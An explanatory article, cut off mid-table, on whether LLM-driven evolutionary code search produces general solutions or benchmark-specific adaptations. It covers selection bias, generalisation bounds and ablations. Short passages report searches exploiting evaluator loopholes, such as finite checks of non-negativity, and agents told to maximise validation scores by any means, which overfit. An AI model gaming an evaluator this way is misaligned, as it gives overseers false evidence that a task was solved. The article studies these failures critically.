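# Does optimising a benchmark produce general discoveries or narrow adaptations?

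## What is benchmark optimisation, and what would count as a general discovery?

Benchmark optimisation means improving a program, a model or a design by measuring many versions of it on a fixed test and keeping the ones that score best. The practice is older than modern AI, but since 2023 language models have taken over much of the work. In evolutionary code search, a language model rewrites programs, a separate program (the evaluator) runs and scores each rewrite, and the best programs are used to start the next round. Such systems have found new mathematical constructions, scheduling rules for data centres and faster code for AI chips. Whether each result also works beyond the test that selected it is a separate question.

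We can't tell from the score whether a search has made a general discovery or a narrow adaptation, because several quite different things can raise it. In online bin packing, for example, items arrive one at a time, and a rule must place each in a bin immediately and permanently, with the aim of using few bins. In *AgenticEvolve*, Peng, Lan and colleagues (2026) gave their search system 100 sequences of 120 items, with item sizes between 20 and 100 and bins that hold 150. Each sequence is an instance, one concrete case of the problem, and each rule the search proposes is a candidate. The search started from Best Fit, an old rule that puts each item in the fullest bin with room for it.

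Suppose the search ends with a rule that uses fewer bins than Best Fit on those 100 sequences. The higher score could have several explanations. The rule may be a better packing rule in general. It may rely on the fact that no item is smaller than 20, so that a bin with 19 units left can't take another item, which could make it worse on lists with small items. It may be no better than Best Fit and have been lucky on these sequences, which is a real danger when it is the top scorer among many candidates. It may be an old rule with better constants, or the evaluator may have a bug.

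A held-out test uses only cases that played no part in the search or in choosing its winner. It rules out some of these explanations, and the number depends on how much the held-out cases differ from the scored ones.

### One round of the search

The recipe comes from FunSearch, which Google DeepMind announced in December 2023. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues applied it to the cap set problem in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*. The problem is to find the largest set of points in an n-dimensional grid, with three positions along each axis, such that no three points lie on a line. Before the search starts, a person writes three pieces of code. The evaluator checks that a set is valid and returns its size. A fixed skeleton goes through the points in order of priority and adds each one that keeps the set valid. The seed program, which is the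 only part that evolves, is the function that assigns the priorities, and it initially gives every point a zero.

A round then runs as follows:

1. The system draws two programs from its archive, favouring short ones with high scores, and puts them in a prompt in order of score.
2. The language model writes what ought to be the next, better version.
3. The evaluator runs this candidate on the chosen inputs, here various values of n, and combines the results into one score.
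4. The system discards candidates that crash, run too long or return an invalid set. It stores the rest.

The archive consists of separate populations, or islands. Periodically, the system empties the worst half of them and restarts each from a top program of a surviving island. The search takes many attempts. Peran, Hobor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Large Language Models as Optimizers* that Romera-Paredes and colleagues drew about a million samples from the model, and that only 4 of 140 independent runs produced the main cap-set result.

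*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), which describes a later Google DeepMind system of the same name, made the method widely known. The system keeps FunSearch's loop but works on larger programs. FunSearch evolved a single Python function of 10 to 20 lines, while AlphaEvolve edits whole files of up to hundreds of lines in any programming language. It needs only thousands of model samples, and one evaluation can take hours on specialised chips. The model receives a parent program, some other programs for inspiration and their scores, and usually returns an edit to the parent. Users can also set up a cascade, which tests a candidate on harder cases only after it does well on easier ones.

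This loop selects only for what the evaluator measures. A user who wants simple programs can add simplicity to the score by having a second language model grade it. Much of the human work therefore goes into stating the goal. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve, found that subject experts spent many months discovering the hidden constraints that steered the system toward valid solutions.

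The method itself gives one reason to expect some generality. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) observe in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* that many of the best mathematical objects can be described by short programs, whereas the countless mediocre ones may not match any simple program. A search through programs may therefore favour simple, structured answers. This argument is weaker for long programs, which have room for many special cases.

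### Where the method stands in 2026

Google announced on 9 July 2026 that all Google Cloud customers could use AlphaEvolve, after a private preview that began in December 2025 (Beyer, 2026, *We're rolling out AlphaEvolve widely to solve Google Cloud customers' hardest problems*). A customer supplies a seed program and an evaluator. Google's service then proposes candidates, and the customer's own machines score them (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026, *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*). Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius report many gains, including a 10.4% improvement in warehouse routing at FM Logistic. All of these figures come from Google or its customers, and InfoQ's *Google's AlphaEvolve Reaches General Availability with Evolutionary Code Optimization as a Service* points out that there are no independent benchmarks.

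Open-source versions are common too. One of them, *CodeEvolve* (2025), matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on 5 of 9 benchmarks.

The newest systems give the model more control over the search. In FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, a fixed procedure chooses which earlier programs the model sees. *AgentDiscover* (Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues, 2026) gives that choice to a coding agent, a language model that can run code and use tools. The agent looks up past attempts in a database, tests ideas itself and decides when to submit a candidate. To support this change, the paper cites a comparison of 30 fixed search strategies, none of which reliably beat a simple baseline across models and problems. Peng and colleagues keep the islands and the archive but let an agent run experiments between official evaluations.

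*Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush, 2026) describes another Google DeepMind project, which combines teams of agents with formal verification, the checking of proofs by machine. A proof can cover every input to an algorithm, which no finite list of test cases can do. Without such a proof, a stronger search still gives the user only a score on a limited test.

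### What a search can return

What generalisation means depends on what a search produces. Some searches return a single object, such as an arrangement of 11 shapes packed into a container. The arrangement can beat the previous record, but it can't be run on new inputs. It generalises only if its pattern extends to other numbers of shapes, such as 12 or 1,000.

Other searches evolve a procedure that finds objects. Georgiev and colleagues usually ran AlphaEvolve this way, in what they call search mode. Each candidate is a search program that gets a fixed time, say 100 seconds, to improve on the best construction so far, and its score is the quality of the best object it finds. Early in a run, the best-scoring programs tend to make large, rough improvements, while later ones specialise in fine-tuning. A late program may be useless for anything except polishing one nearly finished construction.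 That doesn't harm the construction, which anyone can check without knowing how it was found, and matters only to someone who hopes to reuse the program on another problem.

An algorithm for unseen inputs is different, because its value lies almost entirely in instances that the search never scored. Examples include FunSearch's bin-packing heuristics and the rule that AlphaEvolve found for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. Peran and colleagues call this tool-creating optimisation, and note that the search takes a lot of computation but the resulting algorithm runs without further calls to a language model. The more widely the algorithm works, the more uses that initial computation is spread over.

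Whether a search produces a single solution or a general method depends partly on how the user sets up the evaluator. Georgiev and colleagues also ran AlphaEvolve in a generalizer mode, in which a candidate has to solve the problem for any n and is scored across a range of values. The same packing problem can yield one record arrangement or a recipe for arrangements of every size.

### Wider use and new use

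A general solution keeps its advantage across a wide class of cases of the same problem. A narrow adaptation has an advantage that depends on features of its test cases, such as the absence of small items that one packing rule relies on. Both terms describe performance on the original problem. Usefulness for a different problem is a separate property, which evolutionary biologists call exaptation.

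Gould and Vrba (1982), in *Exaptation*, complained that biologists used the word "adaptation" both for features that natural selection built for their present role and for any feature that helps an organism now, whatever its origin. They proposed to keep "adaptation" for the first sense, and to call a feature an exaptation if it is useful now but selection did not build it for that use. An exaptation may have evolved for another purpose or for none.

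Gould and Vrba's examples include the black heron of Africa, which uses its wings to fly but also spreads them forward over shallow water to form a canopy, so that it can see fish in the shade. The wings do not seem to differ in structure from those of close relatives that do not hunt this way, so their use as a sunshade is an exaptation. But Gould and Vrba count the nerve and muscle changes behind the posture as an adaptation for fishing.

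Some biologists think the word "exaptation" is unnecessary. Why Evolution Is True's *Why exaptation is an unnecessary term in the science of form* (2015) argues that we don't need a new word for a change of function such as the penguin's wing, an older structure that selection modified for swimming. The term is also hard to apply, as Gould and Vrba grant, because it is hard to find out what a feature originally evolved for. This is much easier with evolved programs, because the evaluator is code, and anyone who has it can read the code to see what selection rewarded.

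A program is a general solution if it serves the same purpose in more cases, and an exaptation if it serves a new purpose. It can be either without being the other. A packing rule that beats Best Fit on lists of every kind would be a general solution even if it had no use outside packing. A rule that wins only on items between 20 and 100 would be a narrow adaptation, but its penalty for leaving gaps too small to fill might improve a program that cuts parts from sheet metal. Critics of benchmark-centred research worry about losing rules like this one, because a rule with a poor score may be discarded before anyone discovers its second use.

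### Scoring well without solving the problem

Evaluator exploitation is a separate outcome, in which a candidate scores well through a flaw in the evaluator without solving the problem, even for the cases in the test. Georgiev and colleagues encountered this in their mathematical experiments. Some of their problems require that a function never be negative. That condition applies at infinitely many points, so an evaluator that checks only a finite number of them can miss violations elsewhere. The search sometimes found such loopholes instead of genuine solutions. Farahbakhsh and colleagues also found that several evaluators from earlier work were open to exploitation, and corrected them.

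Exploitation and narrow adaptation require different checks. Fresh cases expose a rule that packs well only for certain item sizes, because it will do badly on a list with other sizes. A program that exploits a bug may do just as well on fresh cases if the same faulty evaluator scores them, so someone has to check its solution independently of that evaluator.

### Five levels of transfer

How far a genuine solution carries is a matter of degree. It helps to separate five levels of transfer:

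1. New draws from the same distribution. Peng and colleagues tried their final packing rules on 100 new sequences, which they generated in the same way as the scored ones.
2. New sizes. The problem stays the same but the instances grow or shrink. A packing rule might face 5,000 items instead of 120, or a cap-set program might run in a higher dimension than any in its test.
3. New distributions. Most items might now have sizes close to 40, where before they were spread evenly between 20 and 100.
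4. A different task. An example from human mathematics is the work on upper bounds for cap sets, which, as Romera-Paredes and colleagues recount, led immediately to results on the sunflower problem, another question in combinatorics.
5. A principle that people can state without the code. Romera-Paredes and colleagues read one of their evolved programs and noticed that it treated the coordinates in a highly symmetric way. Interpreting the program helped them push well past what it had itself constructed.

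Levels 1 to 3 measure how general a solution is, and exaptation begins at level 4. The levels are only roughly in order of difficulty. A solution can fail at level 3 and still reach level 4, as the sheet-metal example would.

Authors often use "generalisation" for level 1 alone, so it helps to check what a test changed. Peng and colleagues also evolved rules for a simulated workshop, where jobs arrive at ten machines and a rule decides which job goes next. Their final test kept the same five scenarios, each with its own workload and deadlines, and changed only the random arrivals. They state this limit explicitly, saying the test covers "new arrival streams but not new scenarios".

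Other tests are harder to place. Novikov and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to speed up matrix multiplication on Google's chips by choosing how to cut large matrices into blocks. They collected the matrix shapes that Google's engineers use, ran the search on half of them and kept the other half for testing. The test is closer to level 1 because both halves came from the same users, although many of the test shapes would have been new to the search, which suggests level 2. Such a test may be enough for a company that wants faster code for its current work, but it gives much less reason to expect the same gain on shapes that nobody at Google was using.

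## How much of a winning score should be expected to vanish on new cases?

The winner of a search usually scores lower on new cases than it did during the search, even when those cases come from the same source, which is the easiest of the five levels of transfer. The size of the drop depends on how many candidates the search tried, how many cases it scored them on, and how much earlier scores influenced later candidates.

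### Selection bias among equal candidates

Suppose 50 candidates each answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions, and each has a true accuracy of 50%. A candidate's score depends on which questions are in the test, so it varies around 50% with a standard deviation σ of 5 points. The average of the 50 scores will be close to 50%, but the best will be around 61%. On new questions, the winner will fall back to about 50%. This loss of about 11 points is the selection bias, also called the winner's curse, which researchers first documented in auctions for oil leases.

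For N equally good candidates with bell-shaped noise, the expected excess is at most σ√(2 ln N). With 50 candidates, this limit is 2.8σ, or 14 points, while the exact value is 2.25σ, or 11 points. The limit is looser for small N. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) gives exact values of 1.03σ for 4 candidates and 1.77σ for 16, whereas the limits are 1.67σ and 2.35σ.

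The expected excess grows slowly as candidates are added. If the search tries 10,000 equal candidates instead of 50, the expected excess on 100 questions rises from 11 points to about 19. Adding questions reduces the excess much faster. With 50 candidates and 1,000 questions, σ falls to 1.6 points and the expected excess to about 3.6.

This noise is present even when the evaluator gives a program exactly the same score every time. It comes from the choice of instances, so running the winner again on the same instances won't reveal it. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026), which studies language-model leaderboards, points out that the bias remains even when a fixed set of models takes a test once, with no leaked answers, because sorting the scores favours lucky models as well as able ones.

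### When some candidates really are better

In a real search some candidates are better than others, so part of the winner's lead is genuine. Hu and Tang use a formula that animal breeders developed for the same problem. If the candidates' true accuracies have a standard deviation s, the share of the winner's lead over the average candidate that survives on new cases is s²/(s² + σ²). If the true accuracies of the same 50 candidates vary with a standard deviation of 5 points, the winner on 100 questions will lead the average by about 16 points, and half of that lead will survive. On 1,000 questions, about 91% of the winner's lead will survive. Once a search has reached the stage of small refinements, its candidates are nearly equal, so most of any lead is luck.

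The bias also depends on whether candidates are scored on the same instances. When they are, an unusually hard instance lowers every score and leaves the ranking unchanged. Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026), in *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise*, found that winning scores were much less inflated when candidates shared instances than when each had its own, for the same total number of instances. Evolutionary code search normally uses shared instances, and its candidates are often rewrites of one another that fail in the same places. Both lower the bias below the figure for independent scores. Noise that isn't bell-shaped can raise it. For independent noise of any shape, the upper bound that Viakhirev and colleagues proved is 25 points in the example with 50 candidates and 100 questions.

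Hu and Tang measured how far scores fell on new cases when small Qwen language models rewrote their own instructions in a loop. In their main study, the model wrote four new versions in each of 20 rounds, and the loop kept the best one if it beat the current version on a fixed set of test items. When that set had 16 items, the final score on it was 13 to 20 points above accuracy on 600 held-out items. With 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

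GEPA, a widely used program that evolves instructions for language models, also produced inflated internal scores. When Hu and Tang started it from an already good instruction and gave it 16 validation items, its internal scores rose by 25 points on each of two text-classification tasks, but the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points. These experiments evolved instructions rather than code, but the selection step is the same.

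A bias of a few points can still reverse a decision. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tuned prompts for eleven models on maths and law questions. On average, the winning prompt's score was 1 to 3 points above a reference that kept selection and scoring separate, although some of that difference came from the reference's softer selection rule. With random search on the maths questions, the winning prompt's score correctly indicated whether tuning had beaten the default prompt in only 21 of 44 cases.

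### A guarantee for programs fixed in advance

An expected excess is an average over many searches, and a user who has run one search may want a guarantee about its winner. Start with a single program that someone chose before anyone drew the instances. It gets a score from 0 to 1 on each of n independent instances. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, the chance that its average score differs from its true mean by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2nε²). For N such programs, the chance that at least one has so large a gap is at most N times that. If we set this total equal to a small number δ and solve for ε, we get the finite-class bound: with probability at least 1−δ, every gap is at most

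√(ln(2N/δ) / (2n)).

The bound holds for all N programs at once, so it also holds for the winner. The values below are in percentage points, for δ = 5%.

| Instances (n) | 100 programs | 10,000 programs | 1,000,000 programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 91 | 114 | 132 |
| 100 | 20 | 25 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 6.4 | 8.0 | 9.4 |
| 10,000 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |

With 5 instances and 10,000 programs, the bound allows a gap of up to 114 points on a 100-point scale, so it gives no information. Tests this small do occur. *From Heuristic Selection to Automated Algorithm Design* (2026) used five instances to score candidate algorithms during the search and twenty unseen ones for the final check. The winner may still be good, but the five scores can't rule out luck, so the evidence has to come from the twenty new instances.

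### Why short programs are safer

A user who can't say in advance which programs a search will try can count all the programs it might return. There are at most 2^k programs of k bits, so replacing N with 2^k gives a largest gap of

√((k ln 2 + ln(2/δ)) / (2n)).

The set of k-bit programs is fixed before the test exists, so the bound holds for any program in it, however the search found it. The bound is tighter for shorter programs because there are fewer of them, and so fewer chances that one fits the test by accident.

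A packing rule of 200 characters, at 7 bits per character, takes 1,400 bits, so the test would need about 195,000 instances to guarantee a gap of at most 5 points with 95% confidence. It would need far fewer if each instance has a right answer and the program gets every one right. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) restates the classical result for that case, in which the true error rate is at most (k ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/n. A 200-character rule would then need a test of about 19,500 instances to guarantee an error rate below 5% with the same confidence.

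Counting characters overstates how much information most programs contain, because few strings of 200 characters are sensible code. Arora and Zhang (2021), in *Rip van Winkle's Razor*, suggest instead counting the bits needed to explain a result to an expert who knows everything published before the test data existed, and nothing since. They applied this to ResNet-152, an image-recognition network whose top-5 error (the share of images where the right label is not among its five best guesses) was 4.49% on 50,000 test images. Describing how to train it took 426 bits for an expert who already knew the methods of AlexNet, an earlier network, which put the true error below 7.39%. Explaining those earlier methods as well brought the description to 729 bits and raised the limit to 8.49%.

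### When each candidate depends on earlier scores

In evolutionary code search, later candidates depend on how earlier ones scored. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, distinguish this adaptive dependence from two more familiar problems, the luck involved in picking the best candidate in a round and the accumulation of errors over many rounds. Standard corrections for multiple testing address the two familiar problems by adjusting for the number of tests, but they don't address adaptive dependence because they assume that a candidate is independent of the data used to test it.

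In an extreme case, a winning score can fall to chance on new questions, even when the search saw only total scores and never an individual answer. Suppose 50 programs answer yes or no at random, each always giving the same answer to the same question, and we score them on 100 questions. If we then reverse the answers of every program that scored below 50%, a majority vote of all 50 will score about 71% on the same questions, compared with 61% for the best single program. With 1,000 random programs the vote will score about 99%, but in both cases it will score about 50% on new questions.

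The general rates match the example. Arora and Zhang explain that if a researcher writes t models before testing any of them on n cases, the largest gap between a model's score on those cases and its expected score on new ones scales as √(ln t / n). If each model can depend on the scores of earlier ones, the gap can scale as √(t/n). A test of 1,000 cases could then become worthless after about 1,000 models, and a large search may try that many in a day.

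A weaker guarantee still holds when the search uses feedback from the benchmark to choose new candidates. *VERSE* (2026), which describes a system for improving AI agents, uses the principle that the possible inflation depends on how much information the feedback contains. Suppose the evaluator returns the number of instances a candidate passed, which can take n+1 values for n instances. After t candidates there are at most (n+1)^t possible sequences of feedback, and each leads to one final program once we fix the search's random choices. So (n+1)^t replaces N in the finite-class bound. For 50 candidates and 1,000 instances, the bound allows a gap of up to 42 points, compared with 6 points for 50 programs fixed in advance. Returning less information lowers the bound, which is the idea behind the reusable holdout in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015).

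Real searches rarely behave like the majority vote, and reusing the same items can even slow the inflation. In Hu and Tang's loops, a new version had to beat the current version's score, which was already too high. With 16 items, versions that replaced such an inflated one overstated their gains by 5.2 points on average, compared with 9.7 in the model for fresh items. The inflated score may also make a loop reject real improvements, though Hu and Tang could not establish how often.

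### How many instances a tuned algorithm needs

Evolved programs usually contain numerical constants, which can take infinitely many values. The finite-class bound is then infinite, even though the true risk of overfitting may be small. Data-driven algorithm design, the study of how to choose an algorithm from a family by its performance on sample instances, provides a better measure.

*A PAC Approach to Application-Specific Algorithm Selection* (Gupta and Roughgarden, 2015) treats choosing an algorithm as a learning problem. The user samples m instances from an unknown distribution, scores each algorithm in a family between 0 and H on every instance, and picks the one with the best average. The family's pseudo-dimension, which measures how many accidental patterns the family can fit, affects how far that average can differ from the algorithm's expected score on new instances.

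To define it, take some instances and set a threshold score for each. Every algorithm in the family produces a pattern of scores above and below these thresholds. With m instances there are 2^m conceivable patterns. The pseudo-dimension d is the largest m for which some choice of instances and thresholds lets the family produce all of them. Gupta and Roughgarden use a standard theorem that about

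m = c(H/ε)²(d + ln(1/δ))

instances are enough, where c is a constant. With probability at least 1−δ, the sample average of every algorithm in the family is then within ε of its true mean. A finite family of N algorithms has a pseudo-dimension of at most log₂N, so this agrees with the finite-class bound apart from constants.

The knapsack problem shows how an infinite family can have a small pseudo-dimension. Each item has a value v and a size s, and the aim is to pack the most valuable set of items that fits. One family of rules gives each item the score v/s^ρ and adds items in order of score while there is room. At ρ = 0 the rule ranks items by value, and at ρ = 1 it ranks them by value per unit of size. Balcan (2020) stresses in *Data-driven Algorithm Design* that a tiny change in a constant like ρ can set off a cascade of different choices, so a user can't assume that similar settings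 perform alike.

The proof counts how many different results the infinitely many settings of ρ can produce. As ρ varies, the order of the items changes only where two of them have equal scores, and each pair ties for at most one value of ρ. With 100 items there are 4,950 pairs, so the settings produce at most 4,951 different results on one instance and at most 4,950m + 1 on m instances. To fit every pattern, the settings would have to produce 2^m results, which is impossible once m reaches 17. The pseudo-dimension is therefore at most 16. For 1,000 items, the same count gives a bound of 23.

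If scores run from 0 to 1 and averages must be accurate to 5 points with 95% confidence, the formula gives about 7,600 instances, multiplied by c, for the 100-item family. That is far fewer than the 195,000 for an arbitrary program of 200 characters. *How much data is sufficient to learn high-performing algorithms?* (2019) extends the approach to many other families in the same way, by holding one instance fixed and studying how the score changes as the constants vary.

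Some families are much richer. Gupta and Roughgarden show that if a program runs q settings of a greedy rule and keeps the best result, the limit on the pseudo-dimension grows in proportion to q. For a family of sorting algorithms that first divide n numbers into buckets, their limit grows slightly faster than n. All these results concern a fixed program structure, so they apply when a search adjusts the constants of a packing rule, but not when a language model rewrites the rule, because the new program may not belong to any family that anyone has analysed.

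### What a language model's prior adds

The bound for k-bit programs treats all programs of the same length alike, but a language model has learned which programs are plausible. In principle, we could replace a program's length with the probability the model gave it before seeing any scores. A program with a probability of one in a million would then count as about 20 bits, however long its code was.

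*LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* (Singhal, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) proves a result of this kind for a simple procedure. A language model sees some labelled examples and proposes k programs, and the user picks the one that makes the fewest errors on separate validation examples. The allowance for luck depends on k, not on the number of possible programs. The model's knowledge instead determines how likely the k proposals are to include a good one.

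The experiments used k = 5, with 100 examples for proposals and 100 for validation. With GPT-5 Thinking and code tools, the procedure reached 100% accuracy on 10 of 13 tasks, including testing whether 100-digit numbers are prime. In such cases, the validation step alone gives fairly strong evidence. If one of five proposals gets all 100 validation examples right, its true error rate is below 4.6% with 95% confidence.

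That result assumes that validation scores don't influence the proposals, but in evolutionary code search they do. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) studied this adaptive case in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*. They let Claude agents improve machine-learning models on eight datasets, with a validation score after each attempt. Validation and held-out results stayed close over runs of up to several hundred attempts. The validation sets had at least 5,000 examples, which may be why the inflation was so much smaller than with Hu and Tang's 16 items.

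Bertran and colleagues propose that successful strategies overfit little because they are easy to describe. To test this, they had a language model compress each strategy into at most 32 tokens (words or pieces of words), then had a new agent try to rebuild the model from that description without the validation data. The rebuilt model matched or beat the original, counting a shortfall of up to 5% as a match, in 38 of the 41 cases where the first agent had set a new best score.

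They then gave agents direct access to the validation data and told them to maximise the score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out one. None of those 38 results could be reproduced from a 128-token description, and neither could 6 of the other 64. A short description evidently had no room for details of particular validation examples, but it could usually convey a good general strategy.

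The formal guarantee is much weaker than these results. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 32-token description and 5,000 examples, the bound still allows a gap of about 20 points. It also applies to the rebuilt model rather than the original. A bound that used the language model's own probabilities would be tighter, but Bertran and colleagues say nobody yet knows how to construct a suitable prior for such descriptions.

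Length may also be a poor guide to overfitting by language models. In *Evolutionary Search for Automated Design of Uncertainty Quantification Methods* (2026), one model followed an instruction to use at most three input features, but the methods that Claude evolved generalised better with more. The paper conjectures that the model's prior knowledge and selection among whole programs together discourage overfitting.

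All these arguments also require the prior to be independent of the test data. Arora and Zhang's expert must know nothing discovered since the test data appeared. A language model that has read a public benchmark, along with years of papers about what works on it, doesn't meet that condition. The programs it assigns the highest probability may fit the benchmark before the search begins.

### New distributions and fixed targets

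The guarantees assume that new instances come from the same distribution as the scored ones. More data from that distribution can't remove this limit. Even a million packing sequences with no item below 20 wouldn't show how a rule performs on smaller items.

*Discovering Practical Algorithms for Least Squares using Language Models* (2026) describes a search for algorithms that fit a formula to data by minimising the sum of squared errors. The search scored algorithms on two kinds of problem, with a target accuracy of 10⁻⁴. The winner was also faster than all its rivals on problems of other sizes and with other degrees of numerical sensitivity. It still worked when the accuracy target was loosened, but it could not reach a tighter target of 10⁻⁶. Neither the number of problem instances nor the program's length in bits would have predicted which of these changes would make it fail.

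Transfer can also be better than the theorems guarantee. Given examples of length 10, Singhal and colleagues' procedure sometimes found programs that were still correct at length 100. Those programs implemented the exact rule behind the examples, and a rule such as "count the ones in these three positions" works at any length.

There is nothing to overfit when the benchmark is itself the goal. Someone who wants the densest known packing of 11 particular shapes needs to solve only the instance that the search scored, and a valid packing is exactly as dense as its score. Speed records are a partial exception because running times vary, so the fastest of many measured programs may have won because of a lucky run.

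## Where do the gains of evolutionary code search come from?

A higher score that holds up on new cases is a real gain, but the score alone doesn't show what the search improved. An evolved packing rule that beats Best Fit may contain a new method or only better constants. A person may also have described the problem in a way that made good rules easy to find. Or the language model could have written the winning rule from the original prompt, given enough attempts, in which case the evolution added nothing. A constant that suits item sizes between 20 and 100 may need retuning for other sizes, while a better method of choosing bins may keep working.

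Each source of gain needs its own comparison:

| Possible source | A comparison that isolates it |
|---|---|
| New structure or tuned constants | Tune only the constants of one program and see how much of the gain appears |
| Better formulation | Give the same formulation to every search method |
| Extra sampling | Spend the same budget on independent attempts |
| Noise | Score the winner again on new cases |

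### What the edits change

*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu et al., 2026) examines what happens inside a search, using EvoTrace, a collection of records from 121 runs of 100 rounds each. The runs cover five language models and four frameworks: OpenEvolve, an open version of AlphaEvolve; ShinkaEvolve, which is designed to need few samples; EvoX, which changes its own search strategy during a run; and GEPA. Six of the 16 tasks are mathematical, such as packing circles. The other ten come from AtCoder, a Japanese contest site where people write programs that look for good solutions to hard optimisation problems. A companion tool, EvoReplay, lets researchers restore any point in a run and try something different from there.

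The researchers read a sample of edits, settled on nine types, and had a language model label the rest.

| Edit type | What it does |
|---|---|
| Hyperparameter tuning | Changes only numbers or settings |
| Local refinement | Makes a small change inside an existing routine |
| Composition | Adds a component beside the existing ones |
| Architectural change | Replaces a core part of the algorithm with a different approach |
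| Efficiency | Keeps the behaviour but reduces the computation |
| Bug fix | Corrects an error |
| Pruning | Removes a component |
| Refactor | Rearranges the code without changing its behaviour |
| External dependency | Adds or removes a software library |

Hyperparameter tuning was the most common type of edit, but other types were more likely to raise the score. The paper measures this with an odds ratio, which divides the odds of improvement for edits with a given label by the odds for edits without it. The ratio was 3.58 for external dependencies, 1.61 for efficiency and 1.55 for architectural changes. If one in five edits without the label raised the score, these ratios would correspond to success rates of about 47%, 29% and 28% for edits with it.

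The highest ratio, for external dependency, is the least certain. It rests on 104 edits, and external dependency was the only label that failed when a researcher labelled 200 edits without seeing the model's answers. About two thirds of all edits also had more than one label, so the ratios don't isolate the effect of any single kind of change. For example, one edit imported JAX and Optax, two public libraries for numerical optimisation, and also replaced the whole algorithm. This structure was new to the program, but the method was already well known.

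An edit can improve on its parent and still fall short of the best program so far. Tuning was 1.32 times as common among edits that set a new best as among edits in general, almost the same as the 1.34 for external dependencies. The earlier ratios therefore don't show that time spent on tuning is wasted.

A good part of each search revisited code it had already tried. In the median run, about 30% of the lines that edits added repeated lines that the same lineage had deleted, typically five rounds earlier. The paper calls these lines byte-identical, but according to its appendix, the figure also includes changes to comments or spacing and lines that differ only in their numbers. In one run, the search deleted a cooling rate of 0.99992, tried 0.99988, restored the first value, then deleted and restored it again. The amount of repetition depends a lot on the format of the model's answers. On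 one contest problem, number-only repeats made up 20% of the changed lines when a DeepSeek model returned edits, and 2% when it rewrote the whole program.

Pelleriti and colleagues also tested whether progress depended on one lucky program. For each of 36 steps that they call breakthroughs, they sent a model the same prompt ten more times. The model almost never wrote the same program again, yet the new programs reached a median of 76% of the original score. This percentage can overstate how much of a breakthrough was reproduced, because it includes the score the parent program already had. If an edit raises a score from 2.5 to 2.6, a replay that scores 2.5 recovers 96% of the score but none of the improvement. In one of the paper's four illustrative cases, the replays recovered 96% of the score by going back to the parent program.

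### How much tuning alone can achieve

A separate experiment measures the contribution of constants more directly. Write a program as s(θ), where s is its structure and θ is the list of its numerical constants, and let f be the evaluator's score. The tuning ceiling of s is the best score that any choice of constants can give it:

C(s) = max over θ of f(s(θ)).

If E is the best score of the whole evolutionary run, the tuning gap is

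Δ(s) = E − C(s).

Suppose a starting program scores 1.0 and evolutionary search raises its score to 1.8. If tuning the starting program's constants would raise the score to 1.3, the remaining 0.5 of the gain needed new structure. If tuning alone would raise it to 1.8 or higher, none of the gain needed new structure.

To estimate the ceiling, Pelleriti and colleagues had a language model choose up to eight constants in a program and a range for each. They then ran Bayesian optimisation, a standard tuning method, for 24 evaluator calls. The first 8 calls tested random settings, and the method used the results to choose settings for the other 16.

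They applied this to 36 programs from the middle of runs. Tuning improved 22 of them, made no difference to 8, and produced nothing as good as the existing constants for 6. For 15 programs, the paper compares the tuned score with the best score of the entire run, and tuning matched or beat it for 13. The largest difference was on Heilbronn's triangle problem, where the goal is to arrange points so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. The evolutionary run ended at 0.521 after 100 rounds, but a tuned program from the middle of that run reached 0.886.

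On these mathematical tasks, a short tuning run could usually replace the later rounds of evolution. We can't conclude the same about the early rounds, because a mid-run program already contains the structure the search has found by then. To find out how much structure a whole run adds, we would need to tune the original starting programs.

The estimates are also rough. A true ceiling can't be lower than the score a program already has, so 24 calls were clearly too few in at least six cases. Some of the constants set how many steps or restarts a program makes, so part of the improvement may come from extra computing time.

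### Contest programs on private tests

AtCoder ranks contestants on private test cases, but the searches used only public scores. Pelleriti and colleagues therefore scored the best programs from 30 runs on the private cases. They counted 9 runs that improved on both sets, 9 that improved on the public cases but got worse on the private ones, and 12 that made no difference on the private ones. Six of the nine losses were 200 rating points or less, and a few were only one to three points.

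The large changes included both gains and losses. On problem ahc024, OpenEvolve's final program gained 1,606 rating points over its starting program. ShinkaEvolve's final program lost 1,610 on the same problem, even though its public score had risen. OpenEvolve's final program lost 1,995 on ahc046.

Each framework was run only once per problem, so we can't tell from these numbers which one finds more general programs. On ahc027, three of the four frameworks lost points on the private test cases, and Pelleriti and colleagues conclude that the problem predicts overfitting better than the framework does. All of these losses occurred on new cases of the same contest problem.

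### Two simple baselines

Search frameworks can also get credit for what the language model would have done without them. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compares them with two much simpler procedures. Independent sampling sends the model the same prompt many times, runs every program it writes and keeps the best one. Sequential sampling asks for 20 programs, then shows the model three that ran successfully and asks for 20 more, starting again from scratch after ten generations. The three examples are picked at random, so scores don't guide the search and are used only to choose the best program at the end.

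The main comparison used nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve paper. Each method had a budget of $20 per problem for Gemini 2.5 models, enough for 500 to 800 rounds of ShinkaEvolve. All methods received the same plain prompts. The table includes AlphaEvolve's published results for reference, though its budget was probably much higher.

| Problem | Better | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent | Sequential |
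|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality | Lower | 1.505 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
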